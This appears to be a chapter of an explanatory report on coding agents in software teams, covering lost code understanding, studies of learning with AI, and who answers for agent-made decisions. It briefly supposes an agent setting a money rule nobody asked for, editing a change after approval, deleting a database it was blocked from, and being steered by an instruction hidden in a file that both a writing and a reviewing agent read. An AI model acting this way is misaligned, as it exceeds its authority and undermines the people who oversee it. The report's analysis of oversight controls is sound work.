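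## Keeping enough understanding and skill to decide

A business owner who finds that refunds work differently than they did three months ago has the authority to change them back. To use that authority, she needs someone who can explain why the software works this way and what else a reversal would affect. If only the AI agent can answer, she will probably accept whatever it recommends, and her authority will have very little effect.

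### Naur's argument

In the classic paper *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main thing programmers build is their own understanding of how a program relates to the world, which he called a theory, and that code and documents are secondary. A programmer who has the theory can explain which real activity each part of the program handles, justify that part's design, and see how a new demand fits with the existing program.

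Naur describes a team that wrote a compiler and a second team that wanted to extend it for a slightly larger language. The second team had the full code, long written discussions of the design, and the first team's advice. In several major cases it still proposed patches that ignored facilities the documents discussed at length and would have ruined the design's simplicity. The first team spotted these cases instantly and found simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first team's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it useless.

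There are usually many ways to make a change to a program, and all of them can produce the right behavior. Naur thought only someone with the theory of the program could tell which ones fit. Similarly, in Sagenschneider's experiment, an agent with no memory of earlier changes got nearly every new rule right but often broke the old ones.

Feng and colleagues quote a passage in which Naur says that the team that has the theory of a program controls all changes to it, and that the program dies when that team breaks up.

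Naur argued from experience and described only two cases in detail, which is weak support for his claim that no document could convey the whole theory. An agent can also explain and change code, which is part of what he expected of a programmer. But if only the agent can do this, the people with authority over the software depend on it to tell them what their choices are.

### How cognitive debt builds up

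Cognitive debt is the modern name for the loss of this understanding. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a review of what practitioners have written about the problem, defines it as the gap between what people understand and what they need to understand for their present and future work. By this definition, the cottage firm has no debt if it doesn't understand a photo resizer it will never have to change. But it does need to understand how its software handles refunds, because a customer may dispute one.

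van Heesch and colleagues propose three ways in which the debt builds up. These are their own interpretation of the EuroPLoP discussion, so they are hypotheses rather than measurements.

- People accept a decision without understanding the reasons for it, because it looks plausible and any damage seems limited.
- People do think about a decision, but too briefly to remember it.
- An agent asks for confirmation so often that people consent by reflex, as they do with cookie banners. The researchers call this "fly-by approval".

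Fewer permission prompts would help only with the reflex. There is some experimental evidence of the memory problem. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 41% of the students who used ChatGPT couldn't recall a single line of code, compared with 4% of those who worked without it. The ChatGPT users wrote better code but scored lower on a quiz about it, and the gap was the same 48 hours later.

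One focus group participant warned that accepting an AI's working design can also hide the alternatives. The participant thought such an architect has still submitted a proper solution and can still answer for it, but is "just not brilliant anymore". Suppose the cottage firm's agent designs a careful system for retrying failed refunds. A developer could study every line of it without realising that the firm could have avoided nearly all refunds by charging customers' cards only after the cancellation deadline.

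Cognitive debt is a lack of understanding of a particular system. It is different from losing a skill, because a developer who knows nothing about the system can still be excellent at finding faults. A developer can also know the system well but be badly out of practice. Repairing a broken refund requires both knowledge of the system and skill at finding faults.

### Twenty engineers and their agents

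In the summer of 2025, Feng and colleagues studied how 20 software engineers kept or lost control of their work. In the first phase, five senior engineers described and rated problems that take experience to solve, and the researchers turned the highest-rated one into an exercise. In the second, ten juniors with at most a year of full-time work had 30 minutes to debug a web application with Cursor. The application, which was for administrators, froze without showing an error and contained three separate bugs. In the third, five other seniors reviewed the juniors' code, prompts and written accounts of the fault.

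Engineers could follow their own preferences about AI only within company rules. Some employers allowed only approved tools or banned agents entirely, while others required regular use of Cursor. Of the 20 engineers, 16 said their employer actively pushed them to use AI, and several felt that this had quietly taken a choice away from them.

Senior developers kept control in code they knew well by starting with a plan, explaining it at length, giving the AI small pieces of work, and insisting on changes short enough to review. Junior developers did much the same in familiar code, and one wouldn't give an AI any task they couldn't do themselves.

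In unfamiliar code, the juniors swung between relying on the agent too much and avoiding it. Five of the ten fixed all three bugs. One junior who knew little about React, the application's framework, relied heavily on the agent, compared the experience to "free-falling", and fixed one bug. Another who also knew little about React was wary of the agent, mostly asked conceptual questions, and fixed none. Seniors said that in unfamiliar code they would first have the AI trace how a request moves through the program, or compare possible designs, before letting it write code.

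The juniors' average confidence in their ability to code without AI fell from 3.9 to 3.3 out of 5 after the exercise. Six of them lowered their rating, including all three who had started at 5. This doesn't show that they had lost any skill, because half an hour with a hard problem could lower anyone's confidence.

The study used a small convenience sample recruited through LinkedIn and referrals. Everyone worked in the US or Canada, and all ten seniors were men. The researchers watched the juniors work against the clock but mostly relied on the seniors' own accounts, which probably makes the seniors look more disciplined than they are. The comparison between familiar and unfamiliar code is more convincing than the one between juniors and seniors, because juniors also kept control where they understood the code. One senior thought this understanding was already fading. He said colleagues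 used to report a fault with a theory about its cause, and now many report only that something doesn't work.

### Trials of learning with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested in a randomised trial whether people learn less when AI helps them. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once, and gave half of them a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone could search the web and had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks. Then, without AI, everyone took a quiz on the library.

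The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (around 50% compared with 65%, according to The Decoder) and wasn't significantly faster. The score gap was widest on debugging questions, perhaps because the typical person without AI had run into three errors during the tasks and the typical AI user only one. Debugging is also the skill people need most when an agent gets something wrong.

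Scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
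| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. But the people in the first row let the AI write the code, as the fourth group did, and needed only four and a half more minutes to understand it. Tamkin works for Anthropic, which has little to gain from this result, so it is somewhat easier to believe.

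Two later experiments tested how well people understand code they have just produced. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 people write one short program alone and another with a chat assistant, then planted errors in both. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in the code they wrote alone, 80% in the code they wrote with AI, and 66.9% in a program they had never seen.

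AI cut the average programming time from about 25 minutes to under 15 and added only 30 seconds to the search for errors. However, people missed 20% of the errors with AI, compared with 11.5% without it. Each program was a single function, and several participants expected the difference to grow with the size of the task. One admitted to stopping once the tests passed and called the rest "a problem for my future self".

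*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to current practice because its experiment used an agent. In it, 54 computer science students built a small browser game, either with an agent that edited the code or with a chatbot that gave only general examples. The agent users built more accurate games but did much worse on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to add features without the agent, most of the agent users' lead disappeared.

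Novices using the agent produced code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less, so a manager can't tell from good work whether the person who submitted it understands it. Students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time understood more than those who accepted everything automatically, though they also knew more to begin with. Their understanding was still below the average for students who had to write the code themselves.

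Some studies find no harm. Oertel and colleagues cite a 21-person experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues that found no major difference in comprehension. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that access to AI raised students' test scores and that a smaller gain remained a week later.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews this research and finds effects ranging from clearly negative to clearly positive, apparently depending on whether the user or the AI does the thinking. In a trial with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students, an ordinary chatbot lowered later exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of answers did no detectable harm. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skills across the population.

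None of the later experiments repeats Shen and Tamkin's exactly. Most lasted no more than a few hours and used students, short tasks or old models, so a firm can't use them to predict how a year with current agents would affect a professional team. But the results do give the firm good reason to check for effects on its team.

### When people can leave the code alone

An engineer could accept all of these results and still think a firm should delegate freely. Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, calls it obvious that people learn less from a task they hand to an AI. But employers pay engineers to deliver working software, and learning is a by-product. Someone who works faster may also learn more overall. A developer who learns 75% as much from each task learns the same amount in total by finishing a third more tasks. Goedecke doesn't know whether this happens in practice, and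 he suspects that nothing really replaces working through code by hand.

The focus group goes further, arguing that people can be responsible for a well-contained component without knowing how it works inside. The cottage firm already depends on a payment provider whose code it has never seen, but it knows what the service should do and can measure whether it does. If an agent writes a component with an equally clear boundary, an engineer can treat it the same way and spend the time on something riskier. The professor with the accessibility system worked in much the same way. He still knew what the system was for, how its parts fitted together and why he had added its checks, which is much of what Naur meant by a theory.

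This works well for the photo resizer, which takes in a picture and returns a smaller one. Refunds are harder to contain because they affect bookings, gift vouchers, emails and the accounts. The firm could measure that 99.9% of refunds arrive within a day and never notice that customers lose the value of their vouchers, because nobody thought to measure it. Somebody has to understand the business well enough to choose what to measure. The payment provider also has staff who understand its code and can repair it. There may be nobody who can do that for a component written by an agent, so the firm should leave the code unread only if it could replace the whole component.

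Agents can also explain code on demand, so people don't need to remember all of it. One of the seniors in Feng and colleagues' study talks a subject through with Claude until it agrees that he has understood. The best quiz scores in the Trio trial came from people who asked for explanations afterwards.

However, code can't show which alternatives the firm rejected or what it once promised a customer. A junior in the same study said that when the reason for a decision is in someone's head, an AI can't supply it. Decision records fill part of this gap, but a person still has to suspect a problem before they can ask about it.

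People who insist on understanding the code are right about the places where parts meet, the rules customers depend on, and anything that handles money or data the firm couldn't recover. Code can go unread, as others argue, if it is inside a well-contained part or the firm can cheaply replace it. At the cottage firm, at least two people should be able to explain from memory how a cancellation moves through the system, but nobody needs to know how the system resizes photos.

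### Practices that preserve understanding

The quickest practice is to have developers explain a change before they merge it. Without looking at the agent's summary, the developer tells the reviewer what the change does for a customer, what else they considered and how it could fail. If they can't, they go back to the code, with the agent's help if they like, and try again. At three minutes each, eight critical changes a day would take 24 minutes.

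Expecting to be asked for an explanation may help people as much as giving one. Oertel and colleagues describe experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues in which people who relied on a tool remembered less afterwards, but the loss almost vanished when they knew a memory test was coming. Those experiments didn't involve software teams. Still, the participants in the coding studies by Oertel's and Balepur's groups had no such warning, so a team that expects questions may well do better than those participants did.

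Feng and colleagues suggest reviewing prompts along with code. The developer submits a description of the problem, the two or three most important prompts, and a short, human-written reason for the approach. In the study's third phase, seniors needed only 12 minutes per junior to spot habits such as prompting repeatedly without reading the answers. This makes prompt review a good way to coach someone, but doing it for every change would take a lot of time. Developers may not want to show their false starts, and one senior compared the practice to questioning someone's use of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Prompts also don't show whether the developer read the answers.

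Regular work without AI protects skill more than it protects knowledge of one system. A focus group participant compared it to the rule that pilots must fly by hand for a set amount of time. The group partly agreed that programming skills are at greater risk than architectural ones, because architects have always spent their time on decisions and trade-offs. None of the trials above tested whether such practice preserves professionals' skills. If a firm tries it, debugging, where the Trio trial found the widest gap, is a better use of the time than typing routine code. Goedecke suggests that engineers may one day need to spend 20% of their time studying their own code. For a team of five, that equals one full-time salary, so most firms would have to limit it to their critical systems.

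Training juniors takes the longest to show results. The seniors in Feng and colleagues' study learned a great deal from their own mistakes, and one said you have to take down a live database to know not to do it. A firm can let juniors make that mistake on a test copy. Before juniors ask the agent about a fault, they should write down what they think is wrong. A senior can then ask them why they chose an approach and what they expect to happen next, as one senior in the study already does.

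This takes up senior developers' time, which many firms are short of. One mentor had told a junior to take any further questions to ChatGPT, and the focus group also regretted that juniors now ask an AI instead of a colleague. Even when the AI answers well, the senior doesn't find out what the junior didn't understand.

If a firm can adopt only one of these practices, it should start with explanations for critical changes. Firms with junior developers should add the coaching early, because otherwise they may eventually have nobody who can judge the explanations.

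### Two tests of a team's understanding

A firm can't test understanding by looking at work done with AI. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people later did worse without AI than their performance with it had suggested. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site and makes a similar point about programmers. Two people can produce the same work with AI when only one of them has learned to do it, and Yao's results suggest that supervised contests that ban AI can distinguish them.

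The first test is whether someone on the team can predict what a change will break. Once a month, the team picks a realistic request, such as moving the refund deadline from 14 days to 10. Two people separately write down everything they expect it to affect, without asking an agent. An agent then makes the change on a test copy, and the team compares the results with the two lists.

Suppose one developer predicts that the change will affect the confirmation email, the terms on the website and the job that puts cancelled dates back on sale. It does, but it also breaks the gift voucher rule and a monthly report for the accountant. If her colleague missed those two as well, they have found a part of the system that possibly nobody understands.

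The request should describe what a customer would see, without pointing to any code. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, agent users did not do clearly worse when they were shown a piece of code and asked what would happen if it changed. In a real system, knowing which piece to look at is probably harder than predicting the effect of changing it.

The second test is whether the team could take over if the agent were unavailable. One junior in Feng and colleagues' study realised how dependent they had become on Copilot only when it went down. A firm can run this test on a quiet day by switching off its agents, planting a fault in a test copy and asking the team to find it, return to a working version and make one small rule change. The team needs to keep customers safe until the agent is back, even if it works more slowly than the agent.

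Another supplier's agent is a sensible backup, and a firm that has one can worry less about how quickly its people write code. But the second agent would start from the same code and documents, which leave out some of the reasons for earlier decisions, so the team should still be able to pass the prediction test.

Both tests are most informative when the person who knows the system best is on holiday. If the team passes only when she is there, her resignation would be enough to cause what Naur called the death of a program. Until a second person can explain how refunds work, the firm should either stop agents from changing that code or replace it with something simple enough for two people to understand.

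## Who answers for decisions an agent made

A team can understand its software well and still not know who should answer when that software harms someone. Suppose the cottage firm's website promises a full refund to anyone who cancels at least 48 hours before arrival. A developer asks the agent to "let customers cancel a booking and get a refund" and doesn't mention the promise. The agent sets the deadline at 14 days, and a second developer approves the 600-line change without noticing the deadline. A customer falls ill five days before her holiday, cancels, and gets none of her £900 back.

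### Four questions about one refund

Someone who asks who is accountable for this could mean any of four things.

| Question | Answer in this case |
|---|---|
| Who caused the result? | The agent chose 14 days, the first developer left out the deadline, the reviewer missed it, and whoever wrote the harness let the agent carry on without asking |
| Who had the authority to decide? | The business owner, who never saw the deadline |
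| Who must explain it? | The business owner to the customer, and the two developers to the business owner |
| Who pays? | The firm, which owes the customer £900 under its own terms |

When a manager asks why nobody checked the deadline, a developer who replies that the agent chose it has only explained where it came from. Answering for a decision includes both explaining it and paying for its consequences, but different parties can do each. For example, the firm can refund the £900 today without knowing how the deadline got into its software.

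The agent appears only in the first row. It had no authority over refunds and has no money. It can generate an explanation, but *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) warns that such explanations come after the fact and cannot replace records the surrounding software captured at the time.

### The person who ships the code

Many experienced developers think whoever ships the code answers for all of it. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) examines the views of four practitioners, all of whom hold the person responsible for the outcome. One of them, Armin Ronacher, wrote, "I still treat every line as my responsibility". Another, Mitchell Hashimoto, asks people never to ship AI-written code without a thorough manual review.

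This view has several advantages. There is always someone to ask about a change, and people who expect to answer for it have a reason to review it carefully. It also stops developers from taking credit for an agent's good work and blaming the agent for the rest.

But it assumes that the person can check what they answer for. The reviewer of the refund change could have seen the number 14, but nothing in the code or the request showed that it was wrong. To know that, they would have had to remember the promise on the website or think to look for one.

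Code review was a weak check on correctness long before agents. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) cites a study of 570 review comments at Microsoft, only 14% of which were about defects. Ronacher's standard also requires reviewing every line, which is impossible for someone with 40 changes to review in five hours.

Aleti and colleagues suggest giving reviewers less code and better evidence, such as the agent's main decisions, its assumptions and what it was unsure about. A line reading "Refund deadline: 14 days (assumed)" would probably have saved the customer £900. But the reviewer then depends on the agent to disclose its assumptions. It is fair to hold reviewers responsible for checks they could have made, but harder to justify holding them responsible for a business rule nobody had told them about.

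### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure despite having had little control over it. Like a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the organisations behind it.

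The reviewer of the refund change is at least partly in this position. Someone else decided how many changes the team would merge, whether the agent had to ask about decisions involving money, and whether the business owner would see the plan. If most people would have missed the deadline in the same circumstances, as most of Anthropic's 1,053 testers missed a planted command, disciplining this reviewer won't prevent the next mistake.

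Farrag and Saber show that settings can limit a reviewer's control however careful the reviewer is. On GitHub, a team can set an approved pull request to merge automatically once its tests pass. Another edit from an agent with write access doesn't cancel the automatic merge. Two optional settings would prevent this problem. One discards old approvals after a new edit, and the other requires approval from somebody other than the last person to add code. Both appear to be off by default. Without them, a reviewer could approve a 48-hour deadline and be listed as the approver of a 14-day deadline after the agent changes it.

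However, a reviewer who had real control and didn't use it is not in a crumple zone. That would be true of the cottage firm's reviewer if they had half an hour, a written copy of the refund terms and the right to reject the change, but clicked "approve" without opening it. Before blaming a reviewer, a manager should find out how much time the reviewer had, whether anyone had told them the rule, and what happened to the last person who held up a release.

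### The firm and the tool's maker

*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* argues for holding the firm strictly liable, which means it pays for the harm even if nobody can prove the firm was careless. Otherwise, the firm could use the agent's apparent reasoning as an excuse.

This suits the customer, who shouldn't have to find out which developer read which line. It is also fair to the reviewer, because the firm sets the staffing, the deadlines and the agent's permissions. But it doesn't settle who has to explain the decision. A firm that treats these refunds as a cost of doing business could pay every claim and never fix the rule.

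Vendors' terms now mostly make the user responsible for an agent's output, though some people would make the vendor pay. Farrag and Saber read 18 policy documents from seven providers and found that those which assign responsibility generally assign it to the user. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating suggestions and bearing the risks of using them. GitHub's terms for individuals require the user to review, test and validate output, but three of its documents for volume customers do not. Those customers may still have such a duty under other law.

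Cursor also sells a product that can approve low-risk pull requests, using criteria the customer has set. Cursor's terms make the customer responsible for this evaluation, even though Cursor's software carries it out. Farrag and Saber object that the resulting approval looks the same whether a person or the software judged the change. They don't think the arrangement itself is contradictory, since someone can delegate a check and remain responsible for it.

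The case for vendor liability is strongest where the customer could neither prevent nor detect the failure. If an agent deletes a database that the firm had correctly blocked it from touching, no reviewer at the firm could have caught the fault in the vendor's permission system. The case is weaker for the refund deadline, because the vendor knew nothing about the 48-hour promise and the firm could have told the agent to ask before setting any rule about money.

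### Whether one person can answer for a large system

The EuroPLoP focus group agreed that a human must always be accountable. One participant said "it should never be 'the AI did it'", because the human's job was to check the work and defend the decision to release it. Another, taking a lawyer's perspective, wanted "one human who is accountable and who I can punish".

The agreement broke down over large systems. One participant predicted that people would not accept a single person being accountable for a huge system. Either the AI vendor would then compensate those it harms, or the organisation would employ enough people to really oversee the system. van Heesch and colleagues report that this part of the discussion got less time than some others, so neither alternative is a worked-out proposal.

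Reviewing 200 changes a day at 30 minutes each would take thirteen full-time reviewers. Punishing one architect who had signed off on all of them would be legally simple, but it would do little to make the next 200 changes safer.

One person can answer for a large system in a narrower sense. A chief executive already answers for work she has never seen, because she chooses who does it, what limits they work under and how much checking the firm pays for. The cottage firm could divide responsibility in the same way. The business owner would answer for the refund rules and for making sure the people who need them can find them. The technical lead would answer for the harness that let the agent set a refund rule. The reviewer would answer for the checks they said they did, and the firm would pay the customer.

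This division works only if the person with the authority hears about the decision. *(No) Separation of Concerns* still lists it as an open research question who keeps control of agent-written code and who is responsible for it.

### European law in December 2026

The law partly settles who pays. Three European Union laws could be relevant, although a British firm has to follow them mainly for what it supplies in the EU.

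The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, without proof of negligence. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) cites a recital that counts software developers, including those that make AI systems, as manufacturers. The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. In May, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December, which many summaries still give. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

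The customer who lost £900 couldn't claim under this directive, which covers injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. She would rely on her contract and consumer law. The directive would apply if the firm also supplied an app that controls the cottages' gas heating, and an agent's change to that app injured a guest. The firm couldn't then avoid liability by showing that a careful reviewer had approved the change.

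The directive also gives firms a reason to keep records. Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025) lists duties to disclose evidence, presumptions that a product was defective, and liability for updates. If a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective. People can generally bring claims for up to ten years after the product reached the market, far longer than most firms keep an agent's logs.

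The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, places security duties on manufacturers of hardware and software. As adopted in 2024, it has required them since 11 September 2026 to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, its main duties will require them to assess security risks, take due care over outside components, and deal with vulnerabilities for a support period that normally lasts at least five years. The Act makes no exception for a library that an agent picked. An ordinary booking website is probably outside the Act, but an app that the firm offers to customers could fall within it.

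The EU's AI Act has rules on human oversight, but they probably don't reach coding agents. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Farrag and Saber find nothing in the Act that classifies coding agents as high-risk. An amendment has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to a July 2026 report in The National Law Review.

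A firm can build a high-risk system using a tool that isn't itself high-risk. If the cottage firm asks an agent to write AI software that ranks job applicants, the oversight duties will eventually apply to the ranking software. A firm that uses AI to evaluate its developers' performance, for instance from their coding transcripts, could also be running a high-risk system.

Article 26 is a decent standard to adopt voluntarily. A reviewer with 7.5 minutes per change and no right to delay a release lacks the authority Article 26 describes, whatever their job title.

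### When one agent writes and another approves

Audited firms usually have to separate duties so that nobody can approve their own changes. A reviewer may catch mistakes the developer missed, and a developer who wanted to commit fraud would need an accomplice.

Two agents can satisfy the wording of such a rule without giving either protection. If a developer starts the agent that writes a change and also wrote the instructions for the agent that approves it, one person controls both sides. A malicious instruction hidden in a file could also influence both agents, since both will read it.

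The two agents may also tend to miss the same faults. If each misses 20% of serious faults and their misses are unrelated, 4% get past both. If they run on the same model and miss exactly the same faults, 20% get past both and the second review adds nothing. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, and a firm could estimate it by planting faults in test changes.

GitHub's rules for its Copilot agent show one way to keep duties separate. The agent can't approve or merge its own pull request, and the person who asked for the work can't approve it either, so GitHub in effect treats that person as an author. But a firm would weaken this separation if it turned on the option to count approvals from GitHub's AI reviewer.

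By default, Claude Code's auto mode blocks the agent from approving its own pull request or merging one that no human has approved, but a person can override the block. Outside auto mode, Farrag and Saber found only advice to review changes before merging. They identified 15 controls across the tools and GitHub that hold work back until it is checked. Thirteen of these are off until customers switch them on, or are ones customers can switch off or bypass.

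Wang and Liu offer a useful way to keep an AI reviewer without letting it replace the second person. In their scheme, a change is first a candidate, then eligible, then accepted. An agent's review could help make a change eligible, but only somebody with the authority to take on the remaining risk can accept it.

An auditor can test the arrangement by asking whether any one person could get a change into the live system using only the agents, accounts and settings they control. If so, the firm doesn't have separation of duties, however many approvals it has on record. Letting an agent approve spelling corrections may still be sensible, but the firm should write this down as an exception and have someone other than the developers agree to it.

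### What open-source projects require

Open-source projects accept code from strangers they can't realistically discipline or sue, so several have written rules about who answers for AI-assisted work. The best known are the Linux kernel's. *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026) reports that the kernel's maintainers agreed in 2025 that human accountability for every patch was non-negotiable. The resulting rules came out with Linux 7.0 in 2026.

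Every Linux kernel patch carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the contributor certifies their right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to add this line, because only a human can legally certify this. The person who signs must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. An assistant that looks for bugs must give its results to a person and never send anything itself.

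Until recently, contributors also had to label AI-assisted patches. The label originally named the model, but Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, reduced it to "LLM" in July, arguing that model names gave proprietary companies free advertising and gave maintainers little information. In October, the maintainers agreed to drop the label, and the current documentation no longer requires it.

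The Linux kernel project stopped requiring developers to disclose AI use mainly because few of them used the label for it. According to Linuxstans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), only 1,884 of 18,533 changes (10%) in the latest development cycle carried the label, while one maintainer guessed that about 90% of contributors use language models. Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, objected that a rule makes the project's expectations clear even if some people ignore it.

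LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, argues that if the kernel gets worse, nobody will be able to tell whether AI-generated code was the cause. That is a real loss in principle, but labels on a tenth of the changes could not have revealed the cause either. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, and suggested that contributors explain this in the cover letter, which doesn't become part of the code's permanent history.

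Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, defended the decision with a simpler standard: "I expect people to understand what they are doing." His own recent work shows how flexible that standard is. The same month, he published an experimental set of patches for which Claude Code wrote the code and tests and did the review under his direction. He also used AI to understand a bug in code he found too obscure to follow. Tests confirmed the bug and found three more that dated from 2013. Torvalds could explain and defend that work, though perhaps not in the way that Ronacher, who reviews every line, has in mind.

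Other projects have made different choices. NetBSD bans AI-generated code, and Mesa, which makes graphics software, requires contributors to understand any generated code they submit, according to Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026). Debian discussed a draft policy that would require contributors to label AI-generated work, fully understand it and vouch for its security and licensing, but had not decided when LWN covered the debate in March. According to a comment in *Bad example?*, a Fedora forum discussion, Kubernetes wants contributors to disclose AI use in the pull request but forbids them from labeling it in the commit itself.

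A sign-off identifies who has to explain a patch, but not who pays if it causes harm, because open-source licences generally disclaim liability. A company that puts the code into a commercial product takes on that risk. It could also easily adopt the kernel's rule that agents may prepare a change but only a named person may sign it.

### Records that let a firm answer

When the customer complains about her £900, the firm needs to know who asked for the change, which model and instructions the agent used, what was decided and by whom, who approved it, and who can reverse it. Farrag and Saber checked how the documentation for GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Claude Code covers such records at nine points in the work, from assigning a task to deploying the software.

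| Record | What the tools keep | What the firm should add |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | An assigned issue, a comment or a log of the run, depending on the tool | The original request and the name of the person who wanted it |
| Model and instructions | Claude Code names the model in each commit by default, though users can turn this off; Copilot's commits link to the session log | The full prompt, the model version and the context file as it stood that day |
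| What was decided, and by whom | Sometimes a plan in the session, but no reliable list of decisions | A short list of choices about money, data and what customers see |
| Who approved | The pull request and GitHub's log, if someone submitted a review | Whether it was a person or an agent, and what they checked |
| Who can reverse it | Account permissions, which show who is able to but not who has the right | One named owner, and a deputy for when that person is away |

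The vendors' terms expect the user to carry out a check, but none of the four tools has a documented record showing that anyone did. The tools record that someone submitted a review or merged a change. Three of the four also have no documented record at deployment.

The names on commits and replies can also be misleading. Copilot's commits list the agent as author and the person as co-author. Claude Code can post replies to reviewers from the user's account, with only a label in the text to show that an agent wrote them. Cursor's cloud agents sign their commits, which proves the code came through Cursor but doesn't show whether a person or an agent wrote it.

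Some records also disappear. GitHub's audit log keeps a submitted review for 180 days and doesn't record whether the reviewer approved the change or only commented. The pull request page normally still shows who approved, which is how Manji could count the approvals at Bashi AI. Farrag and Saber therefore seem to go too far in concluding that nobody could tell from the published record, seven months later, who had endorsed the change. But a firm that might face a claim ten years after a release should keep its own copy of the approval records.

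The two researchers read the documentation in August 2026, and other readers refuted five of their eight original claims that something was missing. Tools may also do things that their documentation doesn't mention. A firm should therefore check its own tools before it relies on the table.

The reasons for a decision are often missing even when people took part in it. Farrag and Saber cite a study by Peralta and colleagues, who inspected 717 agent pull requests by hand and found no visible reason for 33% of the rejections. Without a reason to consult, an agent or a new developer could easily propose the same change again.

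A review record should contain something that only a person who did the check would know. A box marked "I have reviewed this change" would fix very little, because people would tick it as readily as they answer permission prompts. For the refund feature, the record could read: "Cancelled test bookings three days and one day before arrival. The first returned £900 and the second returned nothing, which matches the terms on the website." The reviewer can write that in a minute, but couldn't truthfully have written a similar note about the 14-day deadline.

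The software around the agent should automatically save the prompt, the model version and the agent's actions. Because these records can contain passwords and customers' details, the firm should set a date for deleting what it no longer needs.

Twice a year, someone who didn't work on the software can pick a merged change that is at least seven months old and affects money or personal data. They then have an hour to fill in all five rows of the table without asking the agent. If the only name they can find belongs to the person who clicked "merge", that person is likely to be blamed for the next failure.
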